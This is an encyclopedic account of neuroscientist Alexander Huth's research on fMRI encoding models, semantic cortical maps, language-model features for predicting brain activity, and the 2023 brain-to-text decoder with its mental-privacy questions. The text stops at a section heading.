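# Alexander Huth: Career, Research and Views on Decoding Language from the Brain

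## Training at Caltech and Berkeley, and the first maps of meaning (2005–2017)

Alexander Huth is a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He builds statistical models that predict a person's brain activity from what the person sees or hears. He is best known for maps of which parts of the cortex respond to which kinds of meaning, and for a 2023 system that turned brain scans into text. He studied at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), earned his PhD in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley in 2013, and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher until 2017. He then ran his own laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, and moved it to Berkeley in summer 2025.

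Huth earned a bachelor's degree in 2007 and a master's in 2009 at Caltech, both focused on computation and neural systems. According to a CV he wrote around 2022, he worked from 2006 to 2008 in the laboratory of Christof Koch, a neuroscientist known for work on vision and consciousness. Melissa Saenz, a researcher there, taught him brain scanning during a project on how the visual cortex reorganizes in people blind from birth. He co-authored her 2008 paper, which showed that in people who had recovered their sight after blindness, a visual area specialized for motion also responded to moving sounds. For his master's, he used eye tracking and behavioural tests to study what draws the eye and how people make choices.

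Huth joined Gallant's group in 2009. The group was already using films and statistical models to study vision, and Huth's first large study there reused the films and design of an earlier study by his colleague Shinji Nishimoto. Gallant supervised Huth's PhD and postdoc and co-wrote both of the papers Huth became known for. From 2016 Huth was also chief technology officer of Caseforge, a Berkeley company that made fitted head cases to keep people still in the scanner.

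### How an encoding model works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes of tissue called voxels and records one signal from each. In Huth's first Berkeley study, a voxel measured 2.24 by 2.24 by 4.1 millimetres, and the scanner took a reading every two seconds. The blood-oxygen signal, or BOLD response, lags behind neural activity by several seconds.

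Many earlier fMRI studies chose a few kinds of stimulus in advance, such as faces and houses, and looked for voxels that responded more to one kind than another. This is a good way to find a face area, but it misses responses to anything the experimenter did not include. In encoding-model studies, people instead watch or listen to something close to ordinary life, and the model predicts each voxel's response from features of that material.

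The researcher starts by turning the stimulus into numbers. For a film, each category of object or action gets a 1 when it is on screen and a 0 when it is not. Because the BOLD response comes late, the researcher then makes copies of these numbers with delays of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The predicted response of voxel $v$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum over all categories $k$ and delays $d$:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{k} \sum_{d \in \{4,6,8\}} w_{v,k,d}\; x_k(t-d)$$

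Here $x_k(t-d)$ is 1 if category $k$ was on screen $d$ seconds ago, and $w_{v,k,d}$ is the weight that the regression has to find. With 1,705 categories and three delays there are 5,115 weights for every voxel, while two hours of film give only about 3,600 readings. Ordinary regression would have endless perfect solutions, most of them nonsense. The researcher therefore uses a regularized regression, commonly ridge regression, which looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

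$$\sum_t \left(y_v(t) - \hat{y}_v(t)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k,d} w_{v,k,d}^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Finally, the researcher tests the model on held-out data, which are recordings that were not used in the fitting. The model predicts the response to new material, and the researcher correlates this prediction with the measured response.

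In an example with invented numbers, one voxel's fitted weights at the three delays are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for "dog" and −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 for "talking". In a new film, a dog appears briefly at 0 seconds and somebody talks at 2 seconds.

| Time | From "dog" | From "talking" | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 s | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 s | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
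| 10 s | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. Correlations for real voxels are much lower. In the study described next, only 8% of cortical voxels had a correlation above 0.44, even after correcting for measurement noise.

### Films and 1,705 categories

In *A Continuous Semantic Space* (2012), Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues began by noting that people can recognize thousands of kinds of objects and actions, and that the brain is too small to have a separate area for each. A more efficient layout would place similar categories close together on the cortex, in a continuous map.

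Five men watched two hours of film to provide data for fitting the model, and a separate nine minutes of film ten times to provide data for testing it. Huth labeled each second of the films with nouns and verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges words by "is a" relations, and two other people spot-checked his labels. He used 1,364 labels, and WordNet supplied another 341 broader categories, since a scene with a wolf in it also contains a canine and a mammal. With the broader categories included, the model made statistically significant predictions for 10 to 20% more voxels.

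The model significantly predicted responses to the held-out film in 22% of the voxels in the cortex, at a threshold that chance would pass 1% of the time. These voxels were spread much more widely than the handful of category areas in earlier studies, although the model explained only a modest share of the response in most of them.

Each voxel now had 1,705 weights, too many to inspect directly. Huth and colleagues reduced them with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which the weights differ most from voxel to voxel. In the resulting space, categories that drive the same voxels are close together. This could be an artefact of the films, because if cars and roads nearly always appear together, the weights may link them regardless of how the brain represents them. The team therefore compared the components with ones computed from the film labels alone. For each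 person, six to eight components explained more of the variation in the weights than this baseline did. The team then built a space from four people and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each person in turn. The first four components beat the baseline in four of the five cases. These shared components explained 19% of the variation in the left-out person's weights, compared with 10% for the film-label components and about 26% for the person's own first four.

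The first shared component separates things that move from things that do not. The second separates people and communication from everything else, the third runs from civilization to nature, and the fourth runs from living to non-living things. Four components are almost certainly too few, because accuracy fell when the model used only those four. The full model identified which 18-second stretch of film a person was watching 76% of the time, compared with 49% for the four shared components and 1.9% for guessing. Object size, which earlier work had linked to the brain's layout, was not among the four.

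When the team coloured each voxel by its place in this space and flattened the cortex into a sheet, the colours shaded into one another. Low on the temporal lobe, a region that responds to people gives way to one for animals, then to one for human action and outdoor spaces. The known face areas lie inside the people region. Huth and colleagues concluded that the classic areas are "merely peaks or nodal points" in broad gradients. In 2015 Huth, James Gao, Mark Lescroart and Gallant published pycortex, a tool for viewing such maps. It displays fMRI data on an interactive model of a person's cortical surface.

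Their statistical evidence for gradients comes from comparing nearby voxels. In all five people, voxels next to each other, or with one voxel between them, had more similar positions in the shared space than in any of 1,000 random four-dimensional spaces. This rules out the possibility that any projection of blurry fMRI data would look equally smooth. It is weaker evidence against separate areas, because a patchwork of uniform areas, each several voxels wide, would also make most neighbours alike, and the test did not compare that layout with a gradient.

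The WordNet labels introduce their own bias, which the team acknowledged and which affects rare categories. "Surgeon" appears four times in the films and "man" 1,482 times. If the regression fitted each label separately with a penalty of 100 (an invented figure), the weight for "man" would keep 94% of its average response and the weight for "surgeon" 4%. The model's prediction for a surgeon is therefore based almost entirely on data about people in general.

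### Stories and the 2016 atlas

Huth and colleagues noted that a voxel that responds to both people and animals might be responding to hair, and they suspected that their space mixed visual appearance with meaning. Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) removed the pictures by using speech. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, published in *Nature*, they scanned seven people listening to more than two hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a programme on which people tell true stories about their lives.

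The features were also new. For each word, the team counted how often it occurred near each of 985 common English words in a large body of text. The science blogger Neuroskeptic explained in *Words On The Brain* that a word that often appears near "worry" probably has something to do with anxiety. The 985 numbers form a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The rest of the procedure was much the same, with delays, a regularized regression for each voxel, a test on held-out speech, and principal components of the weights. About four components were consistent across the listeners. The first had to do with people, society and emotion, and the second with how concrete and sensory a word is.

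The resulting semantic map, which shows the kinds of meaning each part of the cortex responds to, covered large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes and was similar across listeners. The group atlas has 77 semantic areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right, a near-balance that was unexpected because textbooks place language mainly on the left. A 2017 paper with Huth and Wendy de Heer as joint first authors found a similar balance. According to the summary in Gallant Lab's *Selected Publications*, sound features appear in the primary auditory cortex, features of articulation further along the temporal lobe and meaning beyond that, with both hemispheres equally involved. Encoding models detect activity that correlates with meaning, so neither study shows that understanding depends equally on both hemispheres. Damage to the left hemisphere is still much more likely than damage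 to the right to cause language loss.

### One atlas from seven brains

To count areas across people, researchers must decide which spot in one brain corresponds to which spot in another. In *PrAGMATiC*, Huth, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) identified problems with each existing method. Researchers can warp one brain's anatomy onto another's, but function does not follow anatomy exactly, and even the primary visual cortex varies in size. Matching responses while ignoring location predicts well, but it would work just as well if everyone's map were completely different. Using a special test scan to find a known area in each person works only for areas that have such a test.

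PrAGMATiC (a probabilistic and generative model of areas tiling the cortex) treats each person's map as one random draw from a distribution that everybody shares. Every area has a centre, and springs connect the centres to their neighbours and to a few anatomical landmarks. The areas, their typical responses and the ideal lengths of the springs are common to the group, while the exact positions of the centres can differ from person to person. An arrangement costs energy according to how far its springs are stretched or squeezed:

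$$E = \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{i,j,s} K_{ij}\,(d_{ijs} - L_{ij})^2$$

In this formula, $d_{ijs}$ is the distance along the cortex between centres $i$ and $j$ in person $s$, $L_{ij}$ is the ideal length of the spring, $K_{ij}$ is its stiffness, and $\beta$ sets how much the whole system can vary. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so one that badly strains the springs is unlikely. Once the centres are placed, each point of the cortex takes the typical response of the nearest centre, which divides the cortex into tiles.

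The algorithm learns the lengths by drawing random arrangements from the springs and checking how well the map from each one matches the person's real data. It then adjusts every spring slightly toward the distances in the arrangements that matched. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two centres lie 20, 30 and 40 millimetres apart in three draws, and that the draws are weighted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 by how well they match. The plain average distance is 30 millimetres and the weighted average is 36, so the spring gets a little longer. Thousands of such steps produce the atlas. With many areas and more than a few people, the method became unstable, and the centres tended to cluster as far as possible from the landmarks. Huth and colleagues fixed this by letting each person's lengths differ slightly from the common ones.

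They tried it on scans of people who wiggled their fingers and toes, moved their mouths, spoke silently or moved their eyes. They collected data from 12 people and fitted 384 areas to the left hemispheres of 11. The predicted hand region started in the wrong place, but after 4,000 rounds its borders closely followed those researchers had drawn manually. This is encouraging, but the hand area is among the easiest to find in the cortex. They left the comparison with rival methods for later.

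### Objections, and what Gallant's laboratory has found since

PrAGMATiC gives every point within an area the same response, whereas three years earlier Huth and Gallant had argued for smooth gradients. The two positions are compatible, because small enough areas can approximate a gradient. But the figure of 140 areas then depends partly on the method and is weak evidence that the cortex really has 140 parts. The 2016 atlas kept the uniform areas, though Huth and colleagues recognised the issue and suggested, as future work, replacing the nearest-centre rule with smooth interpolation and using the data to choose between the two.

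The maps are also coarse. Neuroskeptic thought the method might tell whether someone was thinking of "child" or of "yellow", but would struggle with "blue" against "yellow" or "son" against "daughter". That seems right for the atlas, and part of the reason lies in the features: colour words occur in much the same company, so their 985 numbers are close to begin with. (Huth's later text decoder got further, with a language model to help it.)

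Three of the five film viewers, including Huth, co-wrote the paper, and all five were men aged 25 to 32. Two of the seven story listeners were also authors, again including Huth. Nobody can deliberately produce a pattern across thousands of voxels, and each person's model had to pass its own test on held-out data, so each participant serves as a small replication. Attention is a more serious concern. A 2013 study from Gallant's group, co-authored by Huth, found that looking for a particular category shifts responses across much of the cortex. An author who has spent weeks thinking about categories may well watch a film differently from someone outside the study.

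In 2021 Sara Popham, Huth, Gallant and others reported that the film map and the story map line up along the edge of the visual cortex. Where the visual side responds to a category, the language side just across the border tends to respond to the same one. Timothy Rogers and Matthew Lambon Ralph favour the hub-and-spokes view, in which regions tied to single senses feed a central hub for meaning. In *Semantic tiles or hub-and-spokes?* (2022), they considered whether such maps fit that view or call for a new one. The maps may not be enough to settle the question, because fMRI loses much of its signal at the front of the temporal lobes, where the hub is usually placed.

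The similarity among the 2016 listeners could come from how brains are built, or from their all having grown up and gone to school in Western industrial societies. Data from those seven people cannot show which explanation is right. Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, measured individual differences directly in 24 people who heard the same stories. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase interprets their method as pooling everyone else's voxel weights into one cloud, then computing how far each of a person's voxels must move for that person's cloud to match. The differences were systematic, and largest in regions that respond to social information.

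Despite these differences, individual maps largely agree. According to Gallant Lab's *News*, a group map from 24 listeners should account for about 80% of the variance in any individual's map. Some of the remaining 20% may be noise. Nastase's question about how stable one person's weights are from one set of stories to another bears directly on this. He also noted that the preprint does not link the differences to behaviour. According to its abstract, the differences "may reflect" personal cognitive traits. The laboratory's publication list omits the "may", but the more cautious wording is better without behavioural data.

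In her Berkeley dissertation, *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, Chen (2024) partly answered the question about language and culture. She scanned six native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English while they read more than two hours of stories in each language. She sorted points on the cortex into five groups by the kind of meaning they responded to: family, communication, cognition, places, and numbers and names. Of the points that the models predicted well, 81% fell into the same group in both languages. There were also small, regular shifts between languages. Some patches responded more to numbers and collections in English and more to actions and relationships in Chinese, and others did the reverse.

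The published version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations that are modulated by each language* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Having a first language other than English evidently does not split the map in two. But Chen compared two languages in the same people. Testing the cultural explanation would require comparing people who grew up in different societies, each scanned in their own language. The recordings are public as the *Bilingual Reading fMRI Dataset* and could supply one side of that comparison.

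## The Austin laboratory: predicting brain activity with language models (2017–2025)

Huth's Berkeley maps described the brain's response to stories one word at a time. In 2017 he became an assistant professor of computer science and neuroscience at the University of Texas at Austin, where he set up a laboratory to study phrases and whole stories. Four of the seven doctoral students on the university's list of lab members were in computer science.

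The group reasoned on its University of Texas at Austin research page that building a better predictor of brain activity means learning something about how the brain works. It also judged that even its largest recordings from single people were much too small to test models of how words combine. Much of the Austin work therefore went into finding better features and collecting more data.

### From single words to context

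The 2016 atlas used the same 985 numbers for a word wherever it occurred, so "bank" had the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank". Its model also lost most information about word order, because it added up the features of all the words spoken in the two seconds between scanner readings, usually about six. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore led to almost the same prediction.

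In the 2023 podcast episode *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth*, Huth told Wilson that treating a story as the sum of its words is "obviously blatantly false". His group had still used the same word embedding since 2013, because five years of trying alternatives had produced nothing better.

The improvement came from the first project of his first graduate student, Shailee Jain. In 2018 Jain and Huth, in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, took their features from inside a language model, a neural network trained to predict words from their context. Theirs was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes in one word at a time and carries a running state forward. At word $i$, layer $l$ combines the output of the layer below with its own state after the previous word:

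$$h_{i,l} = \text{LSTM}(h_{i,l-1},\; h_{i-1,l})$$

The state has to help predict the next word, so it needs to retain some information about earlier words. Jain and Huth trained a three-layer network on more than 20 million words of Reddit comments, which they chose for their conversational style. They ran the story transcripts through it and used a layer's 985 state values as the features for each word. Because the old embedding also had 985 numbers, the new encoding models had no more weights than the old one.

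Jain and Huth used the Berkeley group's brain scans of six people listening to 11 stories, about 23,800 words in all. They varied the context from 0 to 19 earlier words in each of the three layers, which made 60 encoding models, and tested them on a separate ten-minute story. Nearly all of them were more accurate than the word embedding. Accuracy rose with context and levelled off after 10 to 15 words, and the middle layer with long context did best.

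Some of this gain did not come from context, since the first layer outperformed the old embedding even with no earlier words. To isolate the effect of context, Jain and Huth first replaced the earlier words with random ones. Then they swapped the contexts of different occurrences of the same word, so that "dog" in "this is my dog" might get the network state from "I saw the dog". Both changes reduced accuracy. The swap is the more convincing test because the features still come from real language containing the right word.

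Short contexts worked best for the auditory cortex and longer ones for higher language areas. Predictions of brain activity levelled off at 10 to 15 words of context, but the LSTM's own word predictions stopped improving at a similar point, so the limit may lie in the LSTM rather than the brain.

### Giving each unit a timescale

Cutting off the context is a crude way to measure how far back in the speech a brain area's responses depend on, partly because it gives the network unnaturally short inputs. In 2020, Jain, Vo and colleagues built the timescales into the network in *Interpretable multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech*. Vy Vo, a researcher at Intel Labs, became a regular collaborator with the laboratory.

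An LSTM unit has a "forget gate", which determines how much of its memory survives each new word. To give a unit a timescale of $T$ words, the team fixed the gate's bias at

$$b = -\log\left(e^{1/T} - 1\right)$$

With this bias alone, the gate keeps a fraction $e^{-1/T}$ of the memory at each word. A unit with a timescale of 4 words keeps 78% per word, and one with a timescale of 64 keeps 98%. In both cases about 37% is left after $T$ words. The timescale of a voxel is then an average over the units, weighted by the squares of its regression weights $w_p$:

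$$T_v = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_p w_p^2 \log T_p}{\sum_p w_p^2}\right)$$

In a made-up example, a voxel with squared weights of 1 on a 4-word unit and 3 on a 64-word unit would have a timescale of 32 words.

The team also had to change how it matched words to scanner readings. The usual method treats each word as a momentary spike, and for a slowly changing feature the sum of the spikes mostly reflects how fast the speaker is talking. This error made the auditory cortex's timescales appear implausibly long. Jain and colleagues interpolated smoothly between words instead.

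In six people who heard 27 stories, timescales lengthened gradually from the auditory cortex towards the parietal lobe, and from the back of the prefrontal cortex towards the front. This broadly agrees with earlier experiments in which people heard scrambled speech, but gives finer detail. Across the whole cortex, the method explained about as much variance as the other versions, although the abstract presents it as more accurate than its rivals. Its main advantage is therefore that its weights are easier to interpret. In 2023 Huth told Wilson that unpublished work by Jain showed longer timescales in the right hemisphere than in the left. If that is confirmed, the two hemispheres do different things even though models predict them equally well.

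### Eighty-one hours of listening

Amanda LeBel, a research assistant in the laboratory from 2018 to 2020, led the work on its public dataset. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings from eight people, three women and five men aged 21 to 34. Each listened to about six hours of stories from *The Moth*, 27 in total, over five sessions. One story played in every session, and the average of the five responses to it served as test data. Three people returned for ten more sessions, which brought them to about 16 hours each and the dataset to 81 hours. The release includes the scans, the timing of every word and speech sound, and code for fitting encoding models.

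The models predicted brain activity better when the team fitted them to more stories. The weights also became more stable, so models fitted to two separate sets of stories from the same person grew more alike. This partly answers the question Nastase later raised about the Berkeley maps.

Many of the laboratory's strongest results come from the three people who had the most data and the cleanest signals of the eight. These results probably show what is possible with good data more than what to expect from an average volunteer. The stories are also all English monologues.

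Other laboratories use the recordings to test ideas about language models. For example, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026), from Dartmouth College, analysed the data from all eight listeners alongside recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

### Does the brain predict words?

Richard Antonello, another doctoral student in computer science, studied why language models predict brain activity so well. In 2021 he, Javier Turek, Vo and Huth compared 100 sets of features from networks trained on different language tasks by measuring how easily one set could be turned into another. The relationships had a simple, low-dimensional structure. Language models and translation models lay between plain word embeddings, features for grammar and meaning, and embeddings of upcoming words. A feature set's position in this structure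 predicted how well it matched fMRI responses, and the structure's main dimension followed the brain's language hierarchy.

A popular explanation for the match is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and registers the errors. In 2021 Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT compared many language models with brain recordings. According to Mesa, in *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*, the models that guess the next word captured the brain responses very well, and Fedorenko concluded that the brain predicts upcoming words too. Jain and Huth's results fit this view, since longer contexts improved the prediction of both words and brain activity. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language Even After a Developmentally Realistic Amount of Training* addresses a possible objection, that these networks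 train on far more text than any child hears.

The best evidence for predictive coding does not depend on language models. *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales* cites studies that found signs of prediction errors in the brain for syllables, words and discourse.

Antonello and Huth replied in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2023). Predicting the next word well requires knowing a lot about language. Huth gave Wilson the examples of syntax, parts of speech and which words go together. A brain that understands speech needs this knowledge whether or not it predicts anything, so a network could match the brain just because its features are general. Antonello and Huth found that skill at predicting future words was not the only or the best explanation for a good match. Within a language model, the features best at predicting the next word matched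 the brain less well than others did.

This is a good answer to the argument from language models, but it does not address the evidence of prediction errors. The brain might also predict meanings rather than exact words, in which case a middle layer could well match it better than the last one. Prediction scores alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Larger models and more data

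*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) tested how much the predictions improved with larger models. The study used about 20 hours of recordings from each of three people, and six versions of Meta's OPT language model with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Accuracy rose by about 15% between the smallest model and the 30-billion-parameter one. (The paper also reports a gain of 4.4% for every tenfold increase in size, which would come to only 10 or 11% over that range.) The gains stopped above 30 billion parameters. Antonello and colleagues suspect that there was too little data to fit the regression for larger models. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 values per word, or 28,672 with four time delays, and about 33,000 scanner readings were available to fit them. The next larger model has 36,864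 values with the delays, which is more than the number of readings. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about whether still larger models resemble the brain.

More brain data improved prediction accuracy far more than larger models did. With the smallest OPT model, using ten times as many stories raised accuracy by 122%. This supports Huth's practice of scanning a few people for many hours.

The team also estimated how much room for improvement was left. Even a perfect model cannot predict noise, so the highest correlation it could reach is

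$$CC_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the person heard the test story, $NP$ is the power of the noise and $SP$ the power of the signal. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, the ceiling is 0.30 after one hearing and 0.71 after ten. By this measure the best models were close to the maximum in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and in higher auditory cortex. The estimate rests on a single story that each person heard ten times.

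### Features from sound, and features from questions

A transcript leaves out the sound of speech. In 2022, Aditya Vaidya, also a doctoral student in computer science, worked with Jain and Huth on networks that learn from raw audio without transcripts. In the auditory cortex, the middle layers of these networks predicted responses better than hand-built acoustic features, speech sounds or networks trained with labels. Earlier layers worked better for areas that process basic sound, and later layers for areas concerned with meaning. Larger audio models were also more accurate in the scaling study, where each tenfold increase in the size of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper improved accuracy by about 32%.

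The values inside such networks have no obvious meaning, which makes the fitted weights hard to interpret. Vinamra Benara, Chandan Singh and others, including Antonello and Huth, proposed a more interpretable method in 2024. They asked a language model a list of yes-or-no questions about each passage, such as whether it mentions a place, and used the answers as features. A large weight on that question means that the voxel's predicted activity depends strongly on whether the passage mentions a place.

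The new features resemble the labels that Huth spent about two months writing for his 2012 film study. They predicted brain responses better than the 985-number embedding and needed only a small number of questions. However, they depend on a person or a model coming up with the right questions, and on the language model answering them correctly.

### What a good prediction score shows

In the scaling paper, Antonello and colleagues write that a model which accurately predicts responses to a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". Huth was more cautious with Wilson the same year, taking a good prediction as evidence that a voxel's activity is related to the features in some way and warning of spurious correlations. Work from 2026 favours Huth's more cautious interpretation.

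Paris and Finn searched a language model's features for the directions that best predict brain activity, and found that 1 to 3% of the original dimensions were enough for full accuracy. These directions also worked for people whose data had not been used to find them. So a language model can predict brain activity very well even when most of what it represents contributes nothing to the prediction. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain gave a similar result, which suggests that the slowness and blur of fMRI are not the reason.

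The directions that predicted brain activity also differed from those along which the model's features vary most. In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues used brain recordings to argue that the brain and language models share a geometry, and this difference complicates their argument.

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted fMRI responses as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with about 1 billion did worse. Larger models had little chance to show the advantage that the scaling laws predict, because the study had only 3,737 readings per person for fitting, about a ninth of what Antonello had, and gave the models at most 20 words of earlier context. The study also found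 that compressing the models damaged their handling of grammar and discourse but usually left brain prediction unchanged. A good brain-prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles grammar as people do.

Jia (2026) is the most sceptical. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia compared language-model features with demanding controls, such as random numbers with the same dimensions or the real features shifted in time. The language model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the best control. After further tests, Jia attributed all 146 final results to the controls.

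These results do not carry over easily to the Austin models. Jia used electrical and magnetic recordings rather than the laboratory's fMRI data, and only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between prediction and measurement. By contrast, *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language* (2024) reports correlations above 0.7 for many voxels in three people with 20 hours of fMRI each. Jain and Huth had also used a demanding control in 2018, when they swapped contexts. Still, Jia is right that a high score cannot support a claim about how the brain works without such controls.

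### Huth on language models and the brain

Huth has been enthusiastic about language models as tools but more reserved about how closely they resemble the brain. He told Mesa that for the first time something other than a human is "able to do something that looks like language", and called the models "wildly useful". Mesa adds that it remains an open question whether they are anything like a human brain.

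Memory is one clear difference between language models and people. Huth explained to Wilson that an LSTM must fit everything it retains into a state of fixed size, while a transformer, the design behind current language models, can access any earlier word in its input. People cannot do that with speech. In 2023 Vaidya, Turek and Huth had people and GPT-2, an early transformer, predict the next word in passages that repeated. Their predictions were similar the first time through but diverged soon after the text began to repeat. When the researchers changed some of the model's components to favour recent words, its predictions became much more like people's.

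## Turning brain scans into text, and the question of mental privacy (2022–2026)

An encoding model predicts brain activity from words. Jerry Tang, a doctoral student in computer science at Austin, worked with Huth on a decoder that uses such a model to produce text from fMRI recordings. They presented it at a conference in 2022 and published it in *Nature Neuroscience* in May 2023, with LeBel and Jain as co-authors. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) noted in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* that decoders that produced continuous language at the time needed electrodes inside the skull. Decoders that worked from outside the skull could only choose among a small set of letters, words or phrases.

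### How the decoder finds the words

The BOLD response is so slow that a single scanner reading mixes the effects of about twenty words. Huth told Oberhaus (2023), in *UT Researchers Use AI to Translate Thoughts Into Text*, that "fMRI sucks" and that he found it shocking that fMRI decoding was possible at all.

The decoder gets around this by proposing texts and checking them against the recording. For a word sequence $S$ and recorded responses $R$, Bayes' rule gives

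$$P(S \mid R) \propto P(R \mid S)\,P(S)$$

Here $P(S)$ is how likely the sequence $S$ is as English, which a language model can estimate. $P(R \mid S)$ is how likely the recording $R$ would be if the person had heard $S$. The encoding model is used to calculate $P(R \mid S)$, which is higher when the model's predicted response is closer to the recorded one.

There are too many possible word sequences to score them all, so the decoder builds the text word by word with a method called beam search. It keeps several candidate texts at once. The language model lists plausible next words for each candidate, and the encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended text. The decoder keeps the texts whose predicted responses best match the recording, then repeats the process.

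Suppose one candidate text so far is "I opened the door and there was". The language model gives "a dog" a probability of 0.02 and "a letter" 0.05. With three voxels and invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Voxel responds to | Recorded | Predicted for "a dog" | Predicted for "a letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Places | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Communication | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
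| Sum of squared errors | | 0.06 | 0.73 |

If the noise in each voxel is independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.25, the recording is $e^{(0.73-0.06)/0.5} \approx 3.8$ times as likely with "a dog" as with "a letter". The language model gave "a letter" 2.5 times the probability of "a dog", so combining the two makes "a dog" about 1.5 times as likely. Because that lead is narrow and the brain is still responding to these words, it makes sense to keep both texts and choose between them after later readings.

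Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system for *The Capacity of Thought* and describe its parts. The language model was GPT-1, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2018. The encoding model used features from GPT-1's ninth layer, with five words of context, to predict activity in the 10,000 voxels where its predictions were best. The decoder chose from a vocabulary of 4,668 words. Each participant listened to podcasts in the scanner for 16 one-hour sessions to provide the data for fitting the encoding model, according to Texas Connect (2023).

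The debate about why language models predict brain activity does not affect any of this. Huth told Oberhaus that the team used GPT "just because it works".

### Stories heard, stories imagined and silent films

The decoder's output is a paraphrase. In an example from UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The decoder kept the topic but almost none of the words, and it changed the speaker from "I" to "she." In another story, a man gets up from an air mattress and presses his face to the bedroom window, expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. In the decoder's version, the narrator walks up to the window, opens it, stands on tiptoe and sees nothing.

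The team hand-picked its published examples to show typical behaviour. According to UT Austin News, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as a close match. Scores based on exact words are low. Suvakovic and colleagues list a BLEU-1 score of 0.23 to 0.25 for the original study, which means roughly that a quarter of the words in the output also appear in the real text.

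Tang and Huth then used the same decoder on tasks it had not been trained for. Participants silently imagined telling a story, and the decoder recovered some of the meaning in text. They also watched four short films without sound, and the decoder accurately described certain events in them. Huth told Texas Connect that the decoder "works on the ideas". A decoder that had only learned the sounds of speech could not have done either task.

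The imagined stories matter most for privacy because participants had nothing to hear or see. Oberhaus writes that the decoder can only recover what a person is hearing or seeing, which is too reassuring. But telling yourself a story on purpose is closer to silent speech than to daydreaming, so success with these stories does not imply that the decoder would work on daydreams.

Tang and colleagues also found that they could decode language separately from several networks in each hemisphere, which agrees with the even balance between hemispheres in Huth's earlier maps. If several regions carry much the same information, the decoder could still work after damage to one of them.

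Tang called the study "a proof of concept", according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. In the same article, Anna Ivanova of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who studies language and the brain, said the results were better than those of all earlier fMRI language decoding.

### Consent and resistance

Huth told Oberhaus that the team found it "scary" when the decoder first worked. He said this was why they tested whether a person could stop it.

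In one test, the team used decoders trained on other people's data and got much worse results. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign that nobody can build a decoder for a person who will not sit through the training. UT Austin News calls the output unintelligible, while the conference abstract says only that these decoders did "substantially worse", a difference that became important two years later.

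In another test, participants whose decoders had already been trained on their own brain scans listened to a story while doing a different mental task, which was enough to disrupt the decoding. The team also played several voices at once and asked participants to follow one. The decoder reconstructed the speech they were attending to.

These results suggest that a person who knows about the decoder and wants to defeat it can do so. They are less informative about anyone else. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) notes that the training data came from members of the laboratory, who understood the system better than almost anyone. Resisting by distraction also takes effort, and the tests do not show how long a frightened or exhausted person could keep it up. A cruder defence is to move, because fMRI requires a still head.

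Tang said the team took the possibility of misuse "very seriously" and wanted people to use such technology only when they chose to. He also said in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023) that nobody should decode a person's brain without their cooperation. He and Huth have filed a patent application related to the decoder.

### One person's decoder on another person's brain

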